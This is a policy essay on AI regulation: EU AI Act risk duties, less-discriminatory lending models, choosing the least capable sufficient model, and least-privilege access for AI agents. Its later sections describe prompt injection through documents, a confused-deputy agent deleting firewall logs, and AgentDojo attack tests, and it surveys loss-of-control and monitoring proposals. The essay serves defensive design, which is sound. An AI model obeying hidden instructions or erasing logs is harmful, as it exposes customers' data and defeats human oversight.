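The EU's AI Act has an order of preference much like the one in chemical safety rules. Article 9 will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to identify risks and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. Developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

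This goes further than the 2024 US chemical rule, which let a refinery build a spill barrier even if it could practicably have switched to a different acid. The feasibility clause is also strict, because it mentions technical feasibility and not cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A developer of software that ranks job applicants must therefore try to make the ranking fairer, but it does not have to ask whether employers would do as well with a structured application form. It also does not have to show whether a less capable model would be enough, although using one might be the easiest way to reduce some of the risks.

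For most high-risk systems, the developer assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can check it later. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 27 will apply to deployers: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe:

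- the process in which they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- who it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what they will do if something goes wrong.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not list alternatives among the things a deployer's assessment must cover. The deployer must send the results to the national authority but does not need its approval. The Act's main list of fines leaves out Article 27, so penalties depend on national law. A deployer that has already done a data protection assessment can build on it, and that assessment's necessity test will often be the only comparison with alternatives the deployer has to make.

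The EU AI Act sets a strict alternatives test for some uses of data. Under the version adopted in 2024, a developer may use sensitive personal data to look for bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Lawmakers could have written a similar condition for the system itself.

### The "similarly safe or safer" model

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer may compare a new model with one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model is no more capable in the relevant ways and has no features likely to raise the risk, the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer".

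METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as an example of what a developer might adopt under the code. In it, the developer reassesses its most capable models at least every six months and gives independent evaluators access to them. A model that is similarly safe or safer is exempt from both requirements.

The comparison is better defined than most because it specifies both the alternative and the hazard, as the Center for Chemical Process Safety recommends. A developer makes it separately for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so a model could qualify for one and fail for another.

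But a developer uses the comparison to show that a new model needs less scrutiny, and never has to explain why the older, safer model would not be enough. A developer with a more dangerous model does the full assessment and can release the model if it judges the risk acceptable. The exemption may still influence some decisions, as the reporting thresholds in Massachusetts did, because a developer could avoid months of work by leaving out a dangerous ability. The time saved is probably too little to matter to a company competing to have the most capable model.

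EU law requires the regulator to consider less restrictive alternatives in this area. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that the Commission can lawfully require a test of a model only if no less restrictive test would be equally effective. The developer, however, does not have to justify the model against safer alternatives.

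### Less discriminatory models in US lending

US lending is the closest working example of a safer-alternatives analysis for models, because people build and test the alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Under the long-standing official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if the lender did not intend the harm. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, but not if that need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means.

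A lender or an outside analyst looks for such means by training many versions of the credit model, dropping some variables, limiting the influence of others or adding a penalty for unequal results. They then compare every version on both accuracy and disparity. The search is practical because many different models can predict defaults about equally well.

Suppose a model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Another version approves 59% and 50%, a ratio of 0.85, but defaults among approved borrowers rise from 5.0% to 5.1%. The second model is less discriminatory. It serves the business need "as well" only if one extra default per thousand loans is acceptable, and the commentary does not specify a limit.

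After criticism from civil rights and student borrower groups, the online lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and it found alternatives that would narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy. The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should give up.

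The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, reported in January 2025 that its examiners had used open-source tools to look for alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. They found some that appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. The bureau examined only a few lenders and presumably chose models it was already worried about. Still, the results suggest that lenders can fail to adopt better options that are available to them, much as Chevron failed to adopt the better pipe at Richmond.

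The legal pressure has since weakened. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against unintentional discrimination, and in November the bureau moved to drop the effects test from Regulation B. In 2026 the duty on lenders therefore comes mainly from state law and, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read as covering unintentional discrimination. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging, among other things, that Earnest had not tested its lending model for unfair disparities.

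The search works in lending partly because a single ratio measures the hazard, lenders have years of repayment data, and retraining a credit model is inexpensive. A housing association cannot retrain its supplier's language model, but it can substitute a smaller one and test both on the same messages. The incentive to search is harder to copy. As under the GDPR, a search that finds a better option becomes evidence against a lender that keeps its old model, so lawyers may advise against looking. An AI rule could make the search compulsory, but the person running it could still stop after two or three weak attempts.

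### Kaminski's criticism

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that risk regulation already reflects a choice to develop and use AI. Regulators who adopt it try to improve systems and tend not to ask whether the systems are too harmful to use at all. Kaminski calls this tendency "techno-correctionist," a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. She wants regulators to move beyond impact assessments, or at least to add other tools.

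Articles 9 and 27 fit her description closely. A developer can comply with Article 9 by improving a system that nobody needs, and a deployer can comply with Article 27 by describing how it will supervise such a system. The lending search also fits, since it starts from a credit model and looks for a fairer one. But the AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, so EU law does not always assume that a system should exist.

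The Canadian, Australian and NIST questions raise the option of using no AI, which answers part of the criticism. They would answer more of it if departments had to test that option, or lost permission when they could not explain their choice. Even then, departments would only be comparing ways to do a task they had already chosen. An agency that wants to predict which families will mistreat their children could conclude that an AI model is more accurate than a checklist without asking whether it should make such predictions.

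Leaving the Canadian backlog alone would also have hurt people, because some claimants were waiting for money they were owed. Kaminski, whose account is short, does not weigh this harm. OMB's requirement to describe the impacts of "not using AI" is therefore useful, provided the agency also describes what it could do instead.

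## Choosing the least capable AI system that suffices

A department can answer Canada's or Australia's question about alternatives without trying a weaker system on even one case. A stricter rule would make a deployer find the least capable system, possibly not AI, that meets a performance standard fixed in advance for the task. Kletz advised keeping less of whatever is dangerous, and this rule would apply that advice to a model's abilities.

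No law appears to require choosing the least capable AI system that suffices. Several researchers have argued for something similar, usually because they fear that people could lose control of AI systems. Some are advising designers, and others want new laws.

### Design advice and proposals for law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote Arbital's *Minimality principle* for the people who will build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of mental work. He argued that each small increase in such a system's power makes it a little more dangerous, so its builders should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world. He judged a plan's danger mainly by the thinking it requires of the AGI, and less by how risky its physical actions look. The system might routinely search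 for solutions within one field, but it would need permission to search every field at once, and its operators would check the results of that search.

Yudkowsky offered this as design advice, not as a legal rule. Most deployers will never build an AGI, but the general-purpose models they buy can draw on every field at once, even for a task like sorting forms.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether very capable AI has to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described how AI could develop instead as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he contrasts an agent, which weighs each action against its overall goals and by default seeks resources and autonomy, with a service, which only has to complete its task. When developers improve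 a service, he says, it becomes more effective at that task, not more general. He describes this forecast in the slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. This matters for deployers because companies now build thousands of narrow services on the same few general models, so an insurer that buys a "claims-sorting service" may be getting a very general system.

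Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to treat narrow systems more gently. He compares systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he lists the kinds he considers least problematic. One is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, like a bot that bids in auctions. Another is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, like a small language model. A third is capable but narrow and easy to control, like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

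Under his proposal, developers and operators of a system that is strong in all three would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. If they could show that the system was weak, narrow or passive, they would face only ordinary liability for fault. He also proposes licensing that becomes stricter with each property:

| System is strong in | Before training | Before release |
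|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus further specifications such as an off switch |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre would prohibit systems above a set amount of computing power until countries agreed to lift the limit.

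These rules would reward developers for leaving out a property, much as reporting thresholds rewarded Massachusetts factories for using less of a chemical. But they classify a system regardless of its use. As long as the developer had the right approvals, an insurer could use a general, highly capable model to sort its post without having to justify the choice.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world and goals of its own to be dangerous in the ways they fear. They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no ability to act. It would generate theories to explain its observations, then use them to calculate the probability that an answer to a question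 is true. Asked whether an insurance claim was for storm damage, it would only reply with a probability.

This is a research plan. The first stage is to adapt an existing model to estimate the worst harm a user's request might cause. The full version needs a new training method. Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures will not be enough without legislation and treaties, but they do not draft any.

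They also discuss limiting intelligence, which is closer to the choice a deployer faces. This can mean training a model on limited data for one task, or "distilling" a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. They think such narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limits made the risk of losing control small enough, though several agents might collude.

The paper also proposes using a Scientist AI to check the planned actions of other AI agents, and says the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. By that reasoning, a deployer who chooses a powerful agent also needs a powerful checker, whereas a weak sorting model could be checked by a weak one.

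Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, of the AI company Hugging Face, focus on how much control people give up. They describe five levels:

1. The model produces an output that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that the developer has written.
3. The model chooses which tool to run and what to put into it.
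4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how each of five levels of agent autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. It concludes that the risks to people grow with each level and finds no clear benefit in the fifth. Its evidence is a review of products and earlier research, with no accident counts, so it supports the claim that risk rises better than any estimate of how much. The claim about benefits is debatable, since many programmers find it useful to have an agent write and run code, though usually within limits the programmers set.

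The paper is a position statement and contains no draft law. It recommends that the industry adopt clear levels for agents, that developers and policymakers keep people in control, and that researchers find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. The levels are useful to a deployer because they show how much control an agent needs for a given task. For example, a system that sorts an insurer's claims needs only the second level.

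Only one of the five proposals, Aguirre's, sets out legal duties in detail, and none explains how a deployer should choose a system for a particular task. Green Software Foundation's *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models*, which aims to save energy, comes closest to such a procedure. It advises organisations to evaluate models against the requirements of the task, to choose a smaller one where it performs well enough, and to avoid "defaulting to the largest available model". It also advises them to repeat the evaluation as better small models appear. This advice is voluntary. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, is also voluntary. It sorts models into three tiers, from specialised to frontier, and recommends practices for each, but it is written for model providers and assumes that the model has already been chosen.

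### The procedure

A version for safety could have six steps:

1. Describe the task without naming a technology.
2. Fix the standard that a system has to meet, and write down the reason for it, before testing anything.
3. List the options, from written rules with no AI to a leading model.
4. Test them on the same cases, starting with the least capable.
5. Stop at the first option that passes.
6. Record the results, and why each weaker option failed.

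The order of testing matters because people find it hard to give up something they have seen working. If the deployer tries the leading model first, its score tends to become the standard, and every other option then looks like a loss. Starting with the least capable system also saves money, since the deployer avoids paying to test systems it does not need.

The standard for sufficient performance should come from the task, and a good starting point is how well the work is done now. If clerks sort 95% of claims correctly and the business copes with their mistakes, a deployer that requires 99% accuracy from an AI system should have to explain why the task now needs higher accuracy.

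The list in the third step should include combinations. For example, a small model could sort the claims it can classify with high confidence and send the rest to a clerk. Keep The Future Human suggests something similar for much more powerful systems, which would consist of several limited components, some of them ordinary software, working together in ways people can follow.

### An insurer's claims sorter

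A hypothetical insurer receives 200,000 claims a year and must send each to the right department. Its clerks get about 95% right, so it sets 95% as the standard. It has four options. Written rules, such as "if the form mentions a windscreen, send it to motor claims", score 88%. A small model scores 95.5%, a mid-sized one 96.5% and a leading one 97.5%.

The small model seems to be the answer, because it is the first to score above 95%. But the insurer has tested it on only a sample of claims, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The usual margin of error, which should contain the true figure about 19 times in 20, is

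1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of claims in the test. For a score of 0.955 on 1,000 claims, that comes to 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The small model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 94.2% to 96.8%, so the insurer has not shown that it passes.

A larger test of about 10,300 claims would settle the question by shrinking the margin to 0.4 points. If the model still scored 95.5%, the bottom of the range would be 95.1%, just above the standard.

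The next table gives the range for each option with three sizes of test, on the simplifying assumption that the scores stay the same:

| Option | Score | 400 claims | 1,000 claims | 10,300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 88% | 84.8–91.2% | 86.0–90.0% | 87.4–88.6% |
| Small model | 95.5% | 93.5–97.5% | 94.2–96.8% | 95.1–95.9% |
| Mid-sized model | 96.5% | 94.7–98.3% | 95.4–97.6% | 96.1–96.9% |
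| Leading model | 97.5% | 96.0–99.0% | 96.5–98.5% | 97.2–97.8% |
| First to pass at 95% | | Leading | Mid-sized | Small |

The insurer's choice of model depends only on the size of the test. An insurer that already wanted the leading model could test the models on 400 claims, follow the procedure exactly, and report that no weaker model had passed.

A rule could prevent this by treating an unclear result as a reason to test more claims before moving up to a stronger system. The rule would need to limit the number of claims tested, because if the small model's true score were exactly 95%, no amount of testing would give a clear result. After about 10,000 claims, the deployer could reasonably move up to the stronger system.

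Larger tests cost more because someone has to establish the right answer for each claim. At two minutes a claim, 10,300 claims would take about 340 hours. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year could afford that, and may also have records of where old claims ended up. Small deployers, such as a housing association with a few thousand messages, could not afford it and would have to rely on tests done by others.

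Suppose the insurer runs the large test on all four options, although the procedure required it to stop at the small model. A manager sees the results and raises the standard to 97%. The mid-sized model's range ends at 96.9%, so only the leading model passes.

The manager's reason may be good. Over a year the small model would misfile about 9,000 claims, the mid-sized one 7,000 and the leading one 5,000, and a delayed injury claim can matter a great deal to the claimant. But the clerks misfile about 10,000, and nobody had thought that intolerable before seeing the leading model's score. The manager's reasoning would also oblige the insurer to upgrade whenever a slightly better model appeared.

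A rule should therefore let a deployer change the standard, provided it records the change, gives a reason that does not depend on the scores, and retests the weaker options on new claims. The insurer would also have to hold every option to the same level of proof. On a test of 1,000 claims, the leading model's range starts at 96.5%, so the test does not show that it meets a 97% standard either.

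The insurer could also reach 97% without the leading model. Suppose the small model can flag the 6% of claims where its confidence is lowest, and a third of its mistakes are among them. If clerks handled those 12,000 claims a year and corrected nearly all of those mistakes, the combined score would be close to 97%. This would be a better use of the clerks' time than having them glance at every decision, because they would see only the cases that need thought.

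A model's overall accuracy can hide its most serious mistakes. If 2% of claims involve serious injuries, a model could misfile all of them and still score 95.5%. The insurer should set a separate standard for those claims and test the model on enough of them to tell whether it meets that standard. The test should also include forms with hidden instructions, since smaller models may be easier to mislead.

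### Whether context matters more than size

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object to laws that measure danger by computing power. They compare an experienced driver taking a large Ford pickup slowly through a city with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 miles an hour. The Fiats are much more dangerous, even though the Ford is more powerful. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one confined to a research laboratory.

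A rule that exempted small models would be a mistake, because the risk also depends on how a model is used. But an analysis of alternatives compares systems doing the same job. If the same driver makes the same delivery at the same speed, a small car will usually do less damage in a crash than a large one. A rule could therefore decide who has to do the analysis based on the use, and then have the deployer rank its options for that use by capability.

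Frazier and Reddie would judge a model's suitability mainly by its training data. Their example is a model trained on English-language records from North American hospitals, which may perform badly in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. A test on the deployer's own cases would reveal much of that problem without requiring developers to disclose their data, which Frazier and Reddie expect them to resist.

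How much a weaker model improves safety also depends on the deployment. The claims sorter can only output the name of a department, so an attacker who took control of the leading model would gain little from its other abilities. The leading model also exists whether or not this insurer uses it, whereas a plant that sends back a railcar of chlorine removes that danger from its neighbours. A weaker model therefore helps most where the system can act, for example by paying claims, or where the deployer keeps its own copy that someone could steal. For a sorter with no other powers, the safety benefit is modest, and the small model's lower price may be a better reason to choose it.

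### Small models gain ability quickly

A requirement to choose a small model would not limit hazard for long if small models soon become as capable as today's large ones. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation RAND, measured how fast this happens. It covered more than 5,000 open models, which anyone can download, and used each model's average score on six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. If that continued, a score that now takes 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would take 7 billion a year later.

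The figure has limits. Puri acknowledges that developers may train models to do well on these tests. The leaderboard left out closed models and its best score was only 52%, so the data do not show how far small models lag behind the leading ones.

Puri also used a simulation to estimate how much computing power someone would need for various harmful campaigns, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign, even at the highest estimate. The simulation did not test whether campaigns using such small models would succeed, though other researchers have found models of 7 billion parameters about as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

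An insurer that chose "a small model" in 2026 and let its supplier keep it up to date could have a much more capable system by 2028, still described as small. The record should name the exact version and its test results. When the supplier replaces that version, the insurer should repeat the comparison, starting again with the least capable system, because an even smaller model may by then meet the 95% standard. However, suppliers often withdraw old models, so the version that was just good enough may no longer be on sale.

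Falling training costs make this principle easier to follow. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training: more organisations can afford a given level of performance, and each organisation gets more performance for its money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The companies that spend the most stay ahead, because the same improvements help them too. A deployer with a fixed standard can therefore meet it with smaller and smaller models, unless it insists on using the best model available.

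Choosing the least capable system works best for tasks where extra ability stops being useful past a certain point. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Sorting claims is probably similar, since the number of departments is limited.

Choosing the least capable system that suffices works badly for contests. In trading or litigation, Pilz and colleagues note, the value comes from doing better than an opponent, so even a small advantage can be worth a lot. An insurer trying to detect fraud is in a contest with fraudsters, who can also buy better models. A standard of "catch 90% of faked photographs" might require only a small model this year and a much stronger one next year. The insurer could still fix the standard in advance, but it would have to expect to need more capable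 models over time, and a rule that pushed it towards weak models could leave it exposed to fraud.

### Ranking models by capability

Choosing the "least capable" system assumes that someone can rank the options, and each simple measure has problems. Size can mislead because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, smaller models that specialise in finance or programming have beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 in their own fields while scoring well below it on general tests. Training compute can mislead too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year, yet Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Computing power is also a poor measure of misuse. Puri found that ordinary business tasks, such as training a recommendation engine, needed more of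 it than the harmful campaigns in the study, so a threshold low enough to stop those campaigns would also block the business tasks.

The most common measure of capability is an average of general tests. Like the single safety score for chemicals, it hides how much each ability counts. Naming the hazard is again the better solution. For the insurer, the relevant abilities might be breaking into computer systems and writing convincing fraudulent messages. If the small model does worse than the mid-sized one at both, it is the less capable option for this purpose, whatever its score in mathematics.

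Sometimes neither system will be clearly less capable overall. Suppose a small model built for programming completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and writes poor letters, while a larger general model completes 20% and writes persuasive ones. The insurer could test both against its 95% standard and, if both passed, choose based on which hazard matters more to its business. If it keeps customers' details on the same network as the model, that hazard is probably hacking. The insurer should record this reasoning so that a reviewer could disagree with the choice without repeating the work.

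Most deployers cannot run hacking tests themselves, so they would have to rely on results from developers or independent testers. Such results are available more often for leading models than for small ones, and a missing result should not count as proof that a small model is harmless. Large differences in ability will usually be obvious, and the ranking will be doubtful mainly between similar systems. An insurer, for example, can see without a precise measure that a set of written rules is less capable than a leading model.

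### A safeguarded strong model is still strong

A leading model that refuses dangerous requests still has the ability to fulfill them, because the refusals are an add-on safeguard. A deployer might want to count such a model as a less capable option because customers and staff cannot get it to write attack code, but Aguirre notes that users can probably remove the built-in safety measures of a model released for anyone to download and modify.

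Safeguards are still worth having, because a hosted leading model with strong filters may be harder to misuse than a small model with none, particularly if the small one is good at writing persuasive messages. The record should describe a model's capabilities and safeguards in separate columns so that the deployer cannot use a filter to move the model down the ranking.

A compressed model can similarly be mistaken for a less capable one. Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision, a technique called quantization, which makes it cheaper to run. The Green Software Foundation sensibly recommends this to save energy. But developers try to preserve as much ability as possible when they compress a model, and Puri names compression among the reasons dangerous abilities are spreading to ordinary computers. A compressed leading model may use a fraction of the electricity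 and still be nearly as good at finding security flaws.

A narrowly trained model never learned most of the abilities in question. A distilled model may have learned more of them, depending on which of the larger model's outputs it was trained on. Distilling a leading model only on insurance claims would probably pass on little hacking skill, while distilling it on a broad mixture of tasks might pass on a good deal. The deployer could not tell from the model's size how much was passed on, so it would need either the developer's account of what the training covered or a test of the ability itself.

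## Giving an AI system the least access it needs

How much access an AI system needs is a separate question from how capable it is. A weak model gives an insurer little protection if the program around it can open every customer's file. Least privilege, a computer security principle since the 1970s, means giving a program or person only the access and permissions a task needs, for only as long as the task needs them.

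Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the principle to David Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of eight design principles. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone has misused a permission.

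The list is still useful, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, taught computer security from the original page. Several of its other principles also apply to AI agents. Access should start from nothing, with specific permissions added. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something and prompt a complaint, while one in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. The system should check every access afresh, and designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Where feasible, a lock should need two keys held separately, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single deception can open it.

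### Why agents are harder to limit

Least privilege is easiest to apply when we can predict what a program will do. A payroll program reads the hours worked and writes payslips every month. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, such as "sort out Mr Hill's storm claim", and works out the steps itself, so the access it needs is harder to predict. It might need only the policy and two photographs. If a photograph shows an extension that the policy does not mention, the agent might also need old letters, a builder's quote and a way to write to Mr Hill.

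Official bodies have not solved the problem of limiting an AI system to the access it needs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, because a person allowed to see each piece may not be allowed to see the combined answer.

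Prompt injection is the other difficulty. The payroll program would treat a hidden instruction as bad data, but an agent that finds one in a builder's quote may obey it and can then do anything its permissions allow.

The attacker may also be an ordinary user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

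Least privilege limits this kind of damage but does not prevent all of it. An agent that must be able to pay Mr Hill's claim can still pay it wrongly if his own documents are misleading.

### The procedure, with an insurer's figures

A deployer can apply the principle in five steps:

1. List the tools, data and actions that the agent could use.
2. Remove whatever the task does not use.
3. Narrow the rest by record, time and amount.
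4. Require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo.
5. Compare the permissions with the agent's logs, and adjust them.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants an agent to settle household claims. The insurer receives 10,000 such claims a month and holds files on 120,000 household customers. The supplier's standard setup lets the agent search and edit all the files, send email, make payments and use a web browser.

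The list in the first step has to include access that the agent gets indirectly. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, many agents inherit the login details of a person or another system. If this agent uses a senior clerk's account, it can do everything the clerk has gained permission to do over the years, and the logs will not show whether the clerk or the agent did it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, points out that an agent with a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them, so an entry that reads "web browser" could include access to the payroll system.

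In the second step, the insurer removes the agent's browser and its power to edit files, but the agent can still add a note. The insurer might also split the work between two agents with separate permissions. One would read the claim and recommend a sum, and the other would make payments without ever seeing the claimant's documents. This helps only if the second agent checks the recommendation against the policy limits. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, other agents come to trust whatever a procurement agent produces, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can approve payments.

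An agent's access can be narrowed by record, so that it can open only one customer's file for each claim, and by time, so that this access ends when the claim closes. It can also be narrowed by amount. With a limit of $500 a claim, a hijacked agent that handles 10,000 claims a month, or about 333 a day, could still pay out about $166,500 in a day. If its normal payments come to $25,000 a day, a daily limit of $40,000 would cut the possible loss by about three-quarters. That limit would block legitimate payments after a big storm, so someone has to be able to raise it, and that person should not be the agent's user.

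The fourth step depends on what "undo" means. A clerk can delete a wrong note, and a bank may recall a payment within hours, but nobody can recall an email that disclosed a customer's injuries. Suppose the insurer requires approval for such emails and for payments above $500, and that a tenth of claims involve one or the other. A clerk would then review about 45 claims each working day. If every claim needed approval, the clerk would have about 450 to review and would probably stop reading them. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, and the latest version of its guidance suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. This could identify a reviewer who approves everything in three seconds without checking it.

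The insurer could review the logs to find permissions the agent never used. It should not remove them all automatically, because a log from a calm May will not show what the agent needs during January storms. The agent also must not be able to alter the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

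These steps don't address needs that change midway through a task. The insurer could let the agent request more access and have a separate program decide. That program could follow a fixed rule that grants read access to Mr Hill's earlier claims, refuses access to other customers' files, and sends all other requests to a clerk. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript", meaning one that allows for human judgement before access. If the agent repeatedly requests the same access for good reasons, the insurer can add it to the standard permissions.

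### What one file per claim changes

The benefit of narrower access depends on how the attack happens and how long it lasts. The table counts the files that an attacker could reach, assuming that each claim concerns a different customer:

| What the agent can open | One claim contains hostile text | Attacker controls the agent for a day | For a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files, all the time | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
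| One file per claim | 1 | about 333 | 10,000 |
| Selected fields from one file per claim | Part of 1 | Parts of about 333 | Parts of 10,000 |

Limiting the agent to one file per claim reduces the exposure from a single hostile document by a factor of 120,000. If an attacker holds the agent's credentials for a month, the limit reduces the exposure by a factor of 12, and after a year it might not reduce it at all. Narrow access therefore needs credentials that expire and someone who notices unusual activity.

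The one-file figure also assumes that the agent starts each claim with no memory of earlier ones. If it carries notes from one claim to the next, hostile text in one document could affect its work on hundreds of other claims. If the agent can also register new claims, an attacker could make it invent one for each customer and open every file, so the insurer should have another system register the claims.

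The third row may be the best choice for simple claims. To assess a broken window, the agent needs the type of cover, the excess and the dates, but not the notes about a customer's illness. A short extract from the file gives it those facts, though someone has to decide in advance what to include, and unusual claims will need more.

The table also shows that the agent works on at most 10,000 of the 120,000 files in a month, so with standing access it doesn't use at least 110,000 of the files it can open, or about 92%. Unused access is common in computing. Microsoft, which has sold software for trimming permissions, reported in 2023 that people and programs in cloud systems used about 1% of the permissions they held. That figure probably overstates the danger because cloud permissions come in large bundles, and it mostly predates AI agents. But an agent that inherits an existing account also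 gets that account's unused permissions.

### Where access limits fall in the order of preference

Limits on access can fall into any tier of the order of preference used in chemical safety. Leaving out the payment tool belongs in the top tier because it makes the agent inherently safer with respect to fraudulent payments. Giving the agent only an extract belongs there too, because the extract contains no health notes to leak.

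A permission check is an add-on safeguard, because the agent can still ask for any file and a program has to refuse every unauthorized request. One common fault is to check once and remember the answer, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that checks permissions only when it starts, which lets an attacker use an old approval to reach account functions.

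Instructing the agent not to open other customers' files is a procedural safeguard, like requiring a clerk's approval, but a much weaker one. It relies on the agent obeying the insurer's text and ignoring the attacker's, and the hazard is that the agent may fail to do so.

A second AI agent that approves the first one's actions is harder to classify. The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This resembles the two-key rule, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the keys held by different programs, organisations or people. Two copies of one model that read the same hostile document may well make the same mistake.

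If the insurer chooses the higher tier and gives the agent no payment tool, a clerk has to make every payment, perhaps hundreds a day, and tired clerks make mistakes too. The insurer would have to compare the losses from those mistakes with the losses that a $500 limit allows. For small claims, a payment tool with tight limits may be the better choice overall, even though it ranks lower.

### Tests of permission limits

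Researchers have measured how well some access limits work. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built simulated workplaces, including a bank, an office and a travel agency, and gave agents 97 ordinary tasks. They hid hostile instructions in the emails and files the agents would read, then counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's goal.

One defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any of that data, and withheld the rest. A user who only wants a summary of some emails does not need a tool that sends money. In tests on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, attacks succeeded more than half the time without a defence and less than a tenth of the time with this one. The agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as before.

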